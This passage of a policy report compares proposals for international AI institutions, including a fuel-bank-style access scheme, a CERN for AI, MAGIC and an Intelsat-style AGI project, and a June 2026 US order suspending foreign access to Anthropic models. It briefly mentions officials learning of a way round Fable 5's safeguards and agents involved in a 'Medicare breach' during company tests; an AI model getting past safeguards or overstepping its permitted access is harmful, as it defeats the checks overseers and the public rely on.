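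These written conditions are the bank's main attraction, since a supplier's government cannot refuse a country uranium merely because the two have quarrelled. But the first uranium arrived in 2019, 13 years after the charity offered its money, and an AI model that took that long to arrive would be useless. No country is known to have used the bank, which may mean that it reassures people or that the market never needed it.

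### Promoting and policing under one roof

Later in 2023, Harry Law and Lewis Ho discussed in *Can a dual mandate be a model* what AI governance can learn from the IAEA's double role as promoter and inspector of nuclear technology. They cite two studies that give reason for caution. Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries which signed agreements for peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they later felt threatened. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in 2014 that countries which received more IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the work of making and reprocessing reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons.

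Neither study proves that the help caused the programmes, since a government that already wanted a bomb had good reason to ask for help with uranium. But that explanation would also worry an AI agency, because its keenest applicants would include some of the most dangerous.

Combining promotion and regulation has advantages. Poorer countries had little reason to join an organisation that only inspected them, and an agency that helps to build a laboratory learns a lot about what goes on inside it. But officials who want to spread a technology may become reluctant to find fault with it. The US Atomic Energy Commission handled both tasks until 1974, when Congress split it, largely for this reason.

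Ho and colleagues divide the tasks between the Collaborative and the Advanced AI Governance Organization, and suggest that only countries that follow the Organization's rules should be members of the Collaborative. This seems the better design because each body could do its own job, and countries would still risk losing their membership if they broke the rules. The two would have to share information, however, or the Collaborative might go on supplying a country for months after inspectors had caught it cheating.

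Brown and Kaplow's result also suggests first offering help that is hard to misuse. Much of the IAEA's assistance goes to cancer treatment, farming and water supplies, which bring a country no closer to a bomb. A tool that reads chest X-rays is similarly low-risk, while a general model that writes excellent code is more like help with the nuclear fuel cycle, because it can also be put to harmful use.

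### Access without power or teachers

Ho and colleagues admit that the obstacles for poorer countries "run much deeper than access alone". About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh put the number of people worldwide without internet access at two billion.

Cheap technology has sometimes spread by itself and done a lot of good. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite a 2007 study by Robert Jensen, which found that when mobile phone networks reached the coast of Kerala, in India, fishermen began calling around to find the harbour with the best price. Their profits rose by about 8% and the price shoppers paid fell by about 4%. Private companies provided the networks, and the fishermen needed almost no training.

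Laptops did much worse in Peru, where the government gave them to pupils in poor rural schools. A randomised trial in 318 schools found no improvement in maths or language after about 15 months. Few teachers had learned to use the laptops in lessons, and hardly any of the schools had internet.

A trial of AI in Benin City, Nigeria, in 2024 had better results. Secondary school pupils used a chatbot in an after-school programme for six weeks, and their test scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large gain for such a short time. But the pupils worked in computer rooms with internet connections, and teachers guided every session. The trial is therefore good evidence for AI combined with this support, but it provides little evidence about the effect of AI alone.

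Ho and colleagues say the Collaborative should work closely with existing aid organisations, find out what its members need, pay for education and infrastructure, and help local businesses use the technology. They expect this to cost a lot and doubt whether it would be better than other kinds of aid. Their doubt seems right if the Collaborative has to do all of this itself, since it would become another World Bank, focused on software. It could instead take a more modest role like that of Gavi, which does not run most of the clinics that use its vaccines. The Collaborative could negotiate prices, pay for work on neglected languages and leave power lines to others, as long as it chose places where somebody was building them.

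Several of the people who worked on these questions after 2023 were at GovAI and Oxford. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, define benefit sharing as efforts to speed up and support other countries' access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. They consider three things that rich countries and companies could share:

- Resources for building AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people. This gives the recipient the most independence.
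- Access to finished systems, through apps, online services or models that anyone may download. The Collaborative would mainly do this.
- Money, such as part of the companies' profits or of the taxes on them. A country could spend it on clinics if it needed those more.

Dennis and colleagues also acknowledge that such efforts may be redundant, because the leading chatbots are already available in most countries and software spreads more easily than machines. They still think deliberate efforts could bring the benefits sooner and to more people. They recommend starting at once with promising, low-risk options, such as basic digital infrastructure and applications aimed at the UN's development goals, while governments discuss the more ambitious ones.

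The UN has started with skills, through a network of 27 capacity-building centres, and Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI with a target of $3 billion. That is less than the $5 billion in Anthropic's 2023 four-year plan to take on OpenAI, according to a news report that Ho and colleagues cite. The fund would be too small to develop frontier models, but it could pay for a lot of skills training, data collection and rented computing power. The centres are useful even if the fund never reaches its target, though people trained there may leave for better-paid work abroad if they lack access to computing power at home.

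The statement that governments signed in New Delhi in February 2026 also supported wider access, through a voluntary charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI. Leading companies at the summit promised to test their models in more languages and to publish general statistics on how people use them. Such tests would help a Collaborative see which languages the market had neglected. None of these pledges requires companies to lower prices or governments to supply chips.

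India's own programme rents advanced chips to Indian researchers and start-ups for less than a dollar an hour, with the government paying part of the cost. A Collaborative could do the same for countries too small to run such a scheme.

### Sharing systems that can do harm

The other main objection is that a programme to spread powerful AI would also spread its dangers. Ho and colleagues want the Collaborative's systems to protect people by repairing weak points in power grids and other vital infrastructure, exposing disinformation campaigns and spotting other AI systems that have gone wrong. Experts could also study dangerous abilities before criminals had them. This work would matter most if training became so cheap that many groups could build harmful models. But a model that can find holes in a bank's software so that they can be repaired could also help someone rob the bank. The systems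 best suited to defence would therefore be among the most dangerous to share.

How members get access matters a great deal. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run it.

| Form of access | Who can cut it off | How the model could spread |
|---|---|---|
| A company runs the model and members use it online | The company or its home government | Users can train a weaker imitation on its answers |
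| The Collaborative runs the model in its own data centres | The Collaborative; the supplier's government can block new versions | A thief or a dishonest employee can copy the weights |
| Each member receives the weights | Nobody | Any member can pass them on |

The fuel bank does not face this choice, because a reactor uses up its fuel and low-enriched uranium cannot be made into a bomb without further enrichment. With AI, the arrangement that makes members' supply most secure also protects everyone else the least.

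Ho and colleagues reply that the Collaborative would need a clear mandate, members who understand the risks, and tight security, especially over the movement of model weights. It might also have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful purposes, or admit only those that accept a set of rules. These are sensible precautions, but they depend on someone being able to tell in advance which states are peaceful. Almost every country with advanced AI wants it for its armed forces, including the countries that would supply the Collaborative. Judgments about a state's peaceful intentions would probably come to depend on how friendly it is with the largest donors.

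Restricting what the Collaborative shares would be easier than judging governments. It could distribute medical and teaching tools widely, let vetted teams in each member country use a strong security model online, and give nobody the weights of the most capable systems. That would give up much of the paper's second aim, since a coalition can hardly counterbalance the countries it depends on for access to its best technology. Ho and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the Collaborative could pursue technology powerful enough to improve international stability while keeping dangerous systems from spreading.

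### Eighteen days in June 2026

In June 2026 the American government decided, for a little over two weeks, who in the world could use two of the most capable models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model but lacks some of the safeguards, and Anthropic reserved it for vetted users, including people who defend computer networks.

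On the evening of 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, wherever they lived. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it.

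The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had uncovered only a few minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, but nationality was a strange test either way, because if the method was dangerous, American criminals could have used it too.

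On 26 June the government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), a Reuters story in ARY News. Anthropic said the approved organisations ran or defended critical infrastructure. The government allowed their foreign employees to use the model too. On the same day OpenAI said it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, at the government's request. Sam Altman objected to "the government picking the customers", and a lawyer for a free speech group complained that nobody knew how officials had chosen them.

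The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, reported that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for releasing future models.

Foreign customers had no part in any of these decisions. Financial Express noted that the order came only days after Anthropic offered early access to Indian companies. Kanishka Narayan, a British technology minister, responded by raising the question of technological sovereignty and citing his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips, according to the Estonian site am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*. Most countries cannot afford to invest that much in AI chips.

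A Collaborative that bought access from Anthropic would have lost it on 12 June along with everyone else. COVAX, the programme Gavi helped run to supply poorer countries with Covid-19 vaccines, had a similar problem. It relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, and when infections surged in India in early 2021, the Indian government held back exports for months. COVAX had hoped to deliver two billion doses by the end of that year but reached its first billion only in January 2022.

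Dennis and colleagues had warned that powerful countries might use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones. The order of 12 June does not seem to have been intended that way, since it also affected American customers and came during a feud between Anthropic and the administration. But any government that watched it now knows that the US government could do the same deliberately to pressure other countries.

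Buying from companies in several countries would reduce the risk. So would an agreement with each supplier's government that listed the grounds for suspending access, modelled on the fuel bank's conditions. Such an agreement probably wouldn't stop a government from cutting off access the same night it learned that a model could help people break into banks. But it could require the government to give its reasons within a few days and to treat foreign hospitals the same way as its own. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after it went on sale, before many customers could have come to depend on it. A similar order a year after a launch would do much more damage.

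## A joint international research or development project

A partnership that buys AI from companies can suddenly lose access to it if a government cuts those companies off. Countries could instead run a laboratory together. The AI Safety Project, the fourth institution in the 2023 paper, is a modest version whose researchers would mostly study models that companies had built. More ambitious versions would build advanced AI themselves, and people call nearly all of them "a CERN for AI".

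### What the Safety Project would do

Ho and colleagues want the Project to have engineers who can run large experiments, as well as computing power and models lent by the developers. Its researchers might measure dangerous abilities, improve training methods, or work out how to monitor a model after release and respond to accidents.

The main reason to do this jointly is that safety research is a public good. A company that finds a better way to control AI agents also helps rivals who paid nothing for the discovery, so it has reason to spend less on such work than the world needs. Governments could jointly fund the shortfall. Ho and colleagues also hope that the Project's standing would attract people who would not otherwise work on safety, and that researchers would share findings faster in one community.

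The researchers expected the American and British governments, leading companies and civil society groups to start the Safety Project, because other countries worried less about the risks. Membership would have to widen later, since developers are more likely to use research that their own country helped to produce. The US government has since turned against global governance of AI, but it may accept the Safety Project more easily than the other three institutions because a laboratory would not regulate anyone.

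### How CERN runs and pays for itself

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 because none of them alone could match American or Soviet physics. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available. In 1993 CERN made the World Wide Web, which one of its staff had invented, free for everyone to use.

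CERN's member countries pay roughly in proportion to their national income. For 2026, CERN lists Germany's share as 20.4%, France's as 13% and Estonia's as 0.17%. France's contribution is 160 million Swiss francs, which implies a total of about 1.23 billion.

Each country sends two delegates to CERN's governing Council, one representing its scientists and one its government. The Council approves a budget every year, and in 2026 it also approved a strategy for 2027 to 2031. It can accept the laboratory's annual report by a simple majority of the countries voting. According to CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year* (2026), recommendations from the Finance Committee, which advises the Council, also need the support of members that pay at least 51% of the contributions. Small countries can therefore influence Council decisions, but they cannot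 pass a recommendation in that committee against the countries that pay most of the contributions.

An AI laboratory could copy this rule, but if the United States paid more than half of the costs, it could block any recommendation in the committee by itself, which no member of CERN can do.

Governments no longer expect to pay for everything at CERN. The first phase of its next collider would cost an estimated €16 billion, and in December 2025 a group of donors, including the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, pledged €860 million, according to Heise's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update*. That is about 5% of the cost, so it gives the donors little power. An AI laboratory that relied on technology companies for half its money would have much more reason to worry about their influence.

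### What went wrong at ITER

ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France, meant to test whether nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, can produce more energy than it takes to start. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed to build it in 2006. They hoped to build it for roughly €5 billion and switch it on in about 2016. The cost has since passed €20 billion, and under a 2024 plan, research will begin in 2034 and the main fusion experiments in 2039.

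The delay comes partly from difficult physics and engineering, and partly from the awkward way the members chose to share the work. They contribute mostly parts instead of money, because each wants its own industry to learn how to make them. South Korea and Europe, for example, each make sections of the same steel vessel. Some of the first sections arrived with edges that did not line up for welding, and repairs took years.

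Governments would probably want to divide an AI laboratory as they divided ITER, with a data centre in each country and contracts for each country's companies. ITER's history is a good argument for having them pay in cash and letting one management team buy everything. Its delays are a weaker warning, because ITER needs thousands of parts that nobody had made before, whereas an AI laboratory could rent working data centres within months.

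ITER has also kept rivals working together. Russia kept delivering parts after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, whereas CERN ended its co-operation agreement with Russia in 2024. But fusion is easier to share than AI, because governments already expect AI to bring wealth and power, while fusion is decades away from providing either.

### Taking researchers away from the companies

Ho and colleagues' first doubt is that the Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most powerful systems. Researchers may need to work closely with those systems to understand them, and the companies need in-house staff who can spot problems before release and stop dangerous tests.

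Ho and colleagues suggest that company researchers could hold a second post at the Project or advise it. They also think the problem would shrink if checking AI for safety became a separate profession from building it. Second posts are easy to arrange, but the companies would still decide what their employees could tell outsiders. A company might also send people to the Project mainly to influence what it studied.

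The Project could have trouble attracting researchers. Physicists go to CERN because it has a collider that exists nowhere else. The closest equivalents in AI are the newest models and the data centres that train them, and companies own both. The Project would be more attractive if it offered freedom to publish and experiments that no company would pay for.

### Which research needs a model's weights

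Their second doubt is about access to models, which companies have strong commercial reasons to refuse. Outsiders could copy a model or learn enough about its design to build another, and a leak could also spread a dangerous system.

The risk depends on the research. Ho and colleagues distinguish two kinds, and two more matter after the events of 2026:

- Researchers can develop safety tests, or practise making a model misbehave (known as red-teaming), through an ordinary online connection.
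- Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it. Researchers need the weights and the design for this, but they may not need the latest model, which is the one companies guard most closely.
- To find out whether a new training method makes an agent stop when a website refuses it, researchers have to retrain a model. They could use an older one or ask the company to run the experiment.
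- To study how agents behaved during a company's own tests, researchers need the company's records. Neither an online connection nor the weights would have revealed the Medicare breach.

The safety institutes' joint tests have avoided much of the problem by starting with Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. The Safety Project could do much of its work this way. But a method that controls an older model may fail on a more capable successor, so the Project would eventually have to check its findings on the newest systems.

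For that stage, Ho and colleagues propose limiting membership, dividing information so that few people see all of it, controlling how each researcher uses a model, and reviewing work internally. These measures make it harder for outside scientists to check the results. At CERN, two separate teams using different detectors found the Higgs boson in 2012, which made the discovery much more convincing. The Project could likewise give two teams separate access to the same model and have them compare their conclusions before publication.

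Companies have become more open to outside evaluators since 2023, but the US order of June 2026 against foreign users of Anthropic's newest models exposed a problem that Ho and colleagues did not discuss. An international laboratory would employ many foreign nationals, so it would have had to stop its work on those models even if it had a good relationship with the company. Such a laboratory would need an agreement with the US government as well as with AI companies.

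### Three meanings of "a CERN for AI"

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that a CERN for AI could supply computing power to any large research project, concentrate on public goods such as medicine and clean energy, or study safety. Other people use the phrase for an organisation that would build the most powerful AI and stop everyone else from doing so. The main proposals now fall into three groups:

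| Proposal | Main purpose | What companies could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research centre, such as the AI Safety Project | Make advanced models reliable and hard to misuse | Build any model, and lend some to the centre |
| Public research facility, as in the European plans | Give scientists and firms computing power and expertise | Build any model, and use the facility |
| Single developer, such as MAGIC | Build the most powerful AI under international control | Build smaller or specialised models, or work for the project |

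A politician who promises a CERN for AI could mean any of these. The first would need a fairly small treaty or none, while the third would need one of the most demanding agreements governments have ever made.

### Europe's public research facility

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a CERN for AI in July 2024 while seeking a second term. In November 2025 the Commission launched the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which EURAXESS, the EU's research jobs portal, had described as a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'". RAISE, which has no building, links existing laboratories and began with €107 million in grants, including for AI models in materials science and climate research, according to Science|Business' *EU's AI science plan gets mixed reception* (2025).

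Many researchers welcomed the grants but wanted more money. Nathan Benaich, an investor who co-writes an annual report on AI, said that after three sessions on RAISE he still did not know what it was. Science|Business also reported that some of the money might not reach projects until 2028 or 2029. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports that companies and foundations including Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind made the first pledges to support RAISE in October 2026, and that this support could be models, computing power or training. Under the same scheme, Mistral and CERN itself plan to build a large AI model for physics.

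Hoos and Irgens, two leaders of a European network of AI laboratories, object to the Commission's use of CERN's name in *The European Commission is playing with words*. They credit CERN's success to its founding treaty, independence from companies and single governments, mix of scientific and political delegates, stable funding, single site, and practice of sending scientists home with new skills. They see nothing like this in the EU's schemes. RAISE clearly lacks the treaty, the long-term funding and the site.

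A single site matters less for AI than the proposals suggest, because AI researchers can use a data centre remotely, while physicists had to gather around a collider. Stable funding seems much more important, since a government is unlikely to attract good people away from companies by offering a grant that ends in three years.

The EU is spending far more on computing power. In July 2026, it opened a competition to build AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running advanced AI that businesses, universities and public bodies could all use (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). The EU could give up to four of them €500 million each and up to three larger ones €1 billion each. National governments would match this, for a total of up to €10 billion, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Applications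 closed on 12 November 2026, and the Commission expects to choose the winners by early 2027.

The gigafactories would provide machines but no shared research programme. The most detailed plan for one is *Building CERN for AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, which estimates a cost of €30–35 billion over the first three years. The proposed institution would study how to make general-purpose AI trustworthy, turn promising ideas into advanced systems, and develop uses and hardware for them. Some programme directors would fund outside teams, while in-house staff would handle the more sensitive research. The members, at first EU countries and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, would have final control.

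The think tank prefers to set this up under existing EU law, as a Joint Undertaking (a partnership that the EU can create without a new treaty). That would be quicker than copying CERN, but the institution would have less of the independence from the Commission that Hoos and Irgens want. The plan also mixes the three meanings, since it proposes a public facility that would work on safety and is meant to eventually be able to build systems as advanced as any in the world.

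### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban on the rest

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the most extreme version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. MAGIC would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban everyone else from training models with more than a set amount of computing power, order cloud companies to block such work, and restrict chip sales to countries that did not join. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans, would be exempt.

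Hausenloy and colleagues think testing a finished model may come too late, because a system might become dangerous while its developers are still training it. MAGIC would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them until it could prove they were safe, and only then build something slightly more powerful. If it could not prove a design was safe, it would stop and wait for better ideas. Companies cannot easily wait while their rivals carry on.

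The second argument for MAGIC is security. Several companies now hold models that spies and criminals would like to steal, and each must protect its own. MAGIC could keep everything at one heavily guarded site with no internet connection, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would see only the parts they needed, accept checks on their private lives, and risk prison if they revealed secrets.

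MAGIC's limits on sharing results are almost the opposite of CERN's policy, under which members promised to publish theirs. Even researchers from MAGIC's member countries would receive findings only after a review. MAGIC is much closer to the American proposals of 1946 for atomic energy, under which an international authority would also have owned the dangerous work outright.

The ban would also be hard to enforce, because about 230 of the chips in the earlier inspection example could reach the limit Hausenloy and colleagues suggest, 10²⁴ operations, in 100 days. GPT-4 probably took around twenty times as much computing, so the limit would have banned companies from training models like those they were already selling in 2023. The proposal doesn't explain how to persuade governments to accept the ban, which is the hardest part.

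### An Intelsat for AGI

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the Oxford research organisation Forethought looks for an arrangement that the American government might join. Its model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States could have built the system alone, but it wanted to win friends during the Cold War. It began with 60.1% of the votes. For important decisions it also needed allies with another 12.5%, or 8.5% on some matters if the members had not agreed within 60 days. Intelsat's satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

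Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this to AI. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to chipmaking. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and agree to restrict other large training runs. The limit would be 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's. Countries that respected the limit without joining would receive a share of the profits and access to some models.

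The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary vote by itself. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Starting a larger training run is not on the list of major decisions. The founders would have to agree on a safety policy for such runs, and the United States could then decide on each run within it.

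Two technical measures are meant to stop the United States from taking over. Leaders of every founding country could switch off the data centres, half of which would be on American soil. Each founder would also hold part of an encrypted copy of the model, and at least six founders would be needed to unlock it. Forethought says this depends on technical feasibility. A government that had seized a data centre might disconnect the switch, and a model has to be unlocked to run. The measures would probably warn the allies more reliably than they would stop a determined government.

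### Who would control the single developer

Forethought tentatively thinks an international project would be the best feasible option, but it worries about concentrated power. Today several companies compete, and governments can regulate them. A single developer would end that competition, and governments would own the developer they regulate. Forethought argues that a project under several democracies would be much less likely to help one leader become a dictator than a project under the American government alone. That seems right, but the argument is weaker when the alternative is well-regulated companies.

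A single laboratory could also fail in ways that several would not. If its scientists wrongly believed that a model was safe, no other laboratory would have a different design to compare it with. One successful spy could also steal everything. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. Citing Yoshua Bengio, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories with independent scientific direction. The network would be harder to guard, but the rest of the plan could stay the same, so it looks like the better version of MAGIC.

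The choice of members could keep the project from ending the race, which is its main benefit. Hausenloy and colleagues want the United States and China to lead together. Forethought assumes that Washington would refuse to have China as a founder, so its plan only invites China to join later, with less power. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is yet set on racing to superintelligence and want the United States to avoid provoking it. Nine allies building AGI together, with much larger training runs than any company could afford, might provoke China.

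The Soviet Union responded to Intelsat with its own satellite system, but it stayed small. China is far better placed to build a rival in AI. Intelsat's members also built separate satellites for their armed forces, so they never had to share the most sensitive technology. Civilian and military AGI would be harder to separate, because the same system could plan both commercial deliveries and military operations.

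The allies' position might not improve in time either. Intelsat's members renegotiated after a few years and capped the American share of votes at 40% from 1973. Forethought's draft treaty provides for new terms within five years of the arrival of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. If AGI changes the world as quickly as Forethought thinks it could, the most important decisions would be made before those talks ended.

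### What a joint project would cost

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. Not all of this is for AI, but much of it pays for data centres and chips. At that rate they spend almost $2 billion a day, more than CERN's members contribute in a year. The comparisons below use approximate exchange rates of $1.17 to the euro and $1.25 to the Swiss franc:

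| Project | Money | Time in which the four companies spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE pilot | €107 million | 1.5 hours |
| CERN | 1.23 billion Swiss francs a year | 19 hours |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion of public money | 6 days |
| Centre for Future Generations' plan | €30–35 billion over three years | 18 to 21 days |

A safety research centre would not have to match the companies' spending. With a budget like CERN's, it could buy the 23,000 chips in the inspection example for about $700 million, at roughly $30,000 each, and have half its first year's budget left for staff and electricity. Those chips would be plenty for experiments on models that companies had already trained, so money is a smaller obstacle for the Safety Project than access to those models.

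It would be much harder for a public facility to build models as good as the companies'. The European think tank points to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did well with relatively little computing power, as a sign that the richest developer does not always build the best models. But even under its plan, spending over three years would be less than the four companies spend in a month.

Forethought expects a single developer's largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. It wants the project to pay for runs three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that the project has a big enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more control. But governments that had spent several trillion dollars to get ahead might be as reluctant to pause as the companies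 are now.

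## How later proposals used and regrouped the four types

Later writers and governments took up parts of the 2023 paper, but they usually divided the work between different organisations. It is hard to tell how much they owe to Ho and colleagues, because several of the ideas were older. In 2018, two academics, Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith, proposed an International Artificial Intelligence Organization. In December of that year, Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI, inspired by the IPCC.

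A citation or a shared author is better evidence of influence. Trager, Carnegie and Ho also worked on the plan for certifying governments, which develops the Governance Organization in much more detail. Bengio's leading role in both scientific assessments is weaker evidence of the paper's influence, because governments would probably have wanted him anyway.

### Seven models and 47 proposed bodies

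Later in 2023, Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos wrote *International AI Institutions* for the Legal Priorities Project, a research group. The review covers 47 proposals for new AI bodies, including all four from the paper, and sorts them into seven models by what each body would do.

Three of the paper's organisations fit easily into one category each: the Commission on Frontier AI into scientific consensus-building, the AI Safety Project into joint research, and the Frontier AI Collaborative into the distribution of benefits and access. The Advanced AI Governance Organization appears in two, the coordination of policy and regulation and the enforcement of standards or restrictions. The split makes sense because officials need a country's trust to help it write its first AI law, while inspectors may have to accuse it of cheating.

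The other two models contain nothing from the paper. The first is political consensus-building, in which ministers negotiate shared norms, as in the G7 and G20. Ho and colleagues wanted scientists to agree on the facts, but they proposed no standing forum where governments would decide what to do about them. The second is stabilisation and emergency response, with examples including the World Health Organization and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the global financial system.

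Maas and Villalobos list the IAEA under four of their seven models. It inspects nuclear sites, keeps a fuel reserve, coordinates safety rules and helps in emergencies, so "an IAEA for AI" could mean several different kinds of institution. Their table also shows which kinds of institution interested people in 2023. It has about sixteen entries for bodies that would enforce rules, eleven for joint research, three for scientific panels and two for emergencies. Governments have since set up scientific assessments but no enforcement body.

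### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, also chose four institutions, but only some of them resemble those in the 2023 paper. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) cites that paper as one of two works showing that the subject had attracted attention. He takes his four from the wider debate and says he is not the first to propose them.

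Belfield begins with national regulation, starting from four duties that governments had begun to place on developers: to announce very large training runs, describe their security, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Each could become stricter over time. Developers might have to ask permission for a run instead of just announcing it, and wait for approval before release instead of just sharing test results. A company that refused to comply would not be allowed to collect the chips it needed.

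An International AI Agency would then align these national rules and check that governments apply them. It would grow out of the network of safety institutes and the AI summits, with trial inspections of data centres as the last step. Belfield makes the agency responsible for safeguards as well as access and benefit-sharing. Ho and colleagues separate these tasks, and the history of the US Atomic Energy Commission supports separating them.

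His Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency as the Non-Proliferation Treaty supports the IAEA. A state without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Each of these chips would have a unique number in a registry, inspectors would randomly check who held it, and later chips might have built-in security features. This fills the gap the 2023 paper left on control of inputs. It is also firmer than Trager and colleagues' plan, which lets certified states withhold chips from others but has no system for tracking them.

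The last of Belfield's proposals is a partnership between the United States, its allies and companies to train the most powerful models. It would begin with a pilot project, gradually absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving the work to large technology companies or single countries. The partnership is closer to Forethought's Intelsat plan than to the AI Safety Project.

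| Task | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | Relies on existing reports |
| Write and align rules | Advanced AI Governance Organization | Political consensus-building; policy coordination | National regulators and an International AI Agency |
| Check compliance | Possibly the same organisation | Enforcement | The same agency |
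| Control chips | Same organisation, without details | Enforcement | Secure Chips Agreement |
| Spread access | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits | The same agency |
| Research or build together | AI Safety Project; possibly the Collaborative | Joint research | Allied partnership |
| Respond to emergencies | No function | Stabilisation and emergency response | No separate body |

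Belfield's plan depends on better AI continuing to require more computing power. He expected the largest training run to grow from about 2×10²⁵ operations for GPT-4 to perhaps 2×10²⁹ by 2030, which would need a data centre using five gigawatts. Only a handful of companies could pay for that, so regulators could concentrate on five to ten. The supply chain is also narrow, with only one to three companies involved in many steps of making AI chips. By comparison, each of the nuclear-related goods on one international export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

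He admits that the plan would be much less attractive if training methods improved a lot, and they have. He also wants the threshold for regulation, which was 10²⁶ operations at the time, to rise so that it affects only a few developers. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with 10²⁵ operations after about 27 months, and a rising threshold would miss that developer. Such a threshold suits a government worried about the newest abilities, but not one worried about how many people can build a model that helps make a toxin.

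Politics has also weakened the first layer. In September 2024, Belfield treated the American executive order on AI as part of an established regime, but President Trump revoked it four months later. Belfield's plan depends on the United States more than on any other country, both to regulate its own developers and to restrict the chips.

In *International Governance of Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager compare forms of governance by who enforces them. Scientists and companies can police themselves, but this fails when someone gains more from a harmful act than they lose through other people's disapproval. National standards can govern the use of AI, but they work less well when countries are racing each other. For technologies with serious military uses, the paper turns to agreements between states, such as a non-proliferation regime that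 also sets norms for how its members use the technology.

Trager also helped write the 2023 paper, but the two works cover different questions. Ho and colleagues ask what needs doing and who could do it. Emery-Xu and his co-authors ask which rules states would keep even when they could gain by breaking them. They therefore have much less use for a scientific commission or a partnership that spreads access, and much more to say about military rivalry. A government could use the eight functions to list tasks, then use the later comparison to rule out those that need a stronger agreement than it can get.

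### The UN advisory body

In October 2023 Guterres convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its interim report of December 2023, *Governing AI for Humanity*, lists seven functions, beginning roughly with those that need the least authority:

- assess regularly where AI is heading and what that means
- make different countries' governance efforts fit together, under a framework that all states can endorse
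- develop and harmonise standards and ways of managing risk
- help countries develop and use AI for economic and social benefit
- cooperate on talent, computing power, data and shared models
- monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses
- hold countries and companies to agreed norms

Most of the advisory body's list overlaps with the paper's eight functions. The advisory body added emergency response, left out joint development of frontier AI and control of inputs, and did not list safety research separately. Any group that started from the IPCC, ICAO and the IAEA would probably arrive at a similar list, so the overlap does not prove that the advisory body borrowed from the paper.

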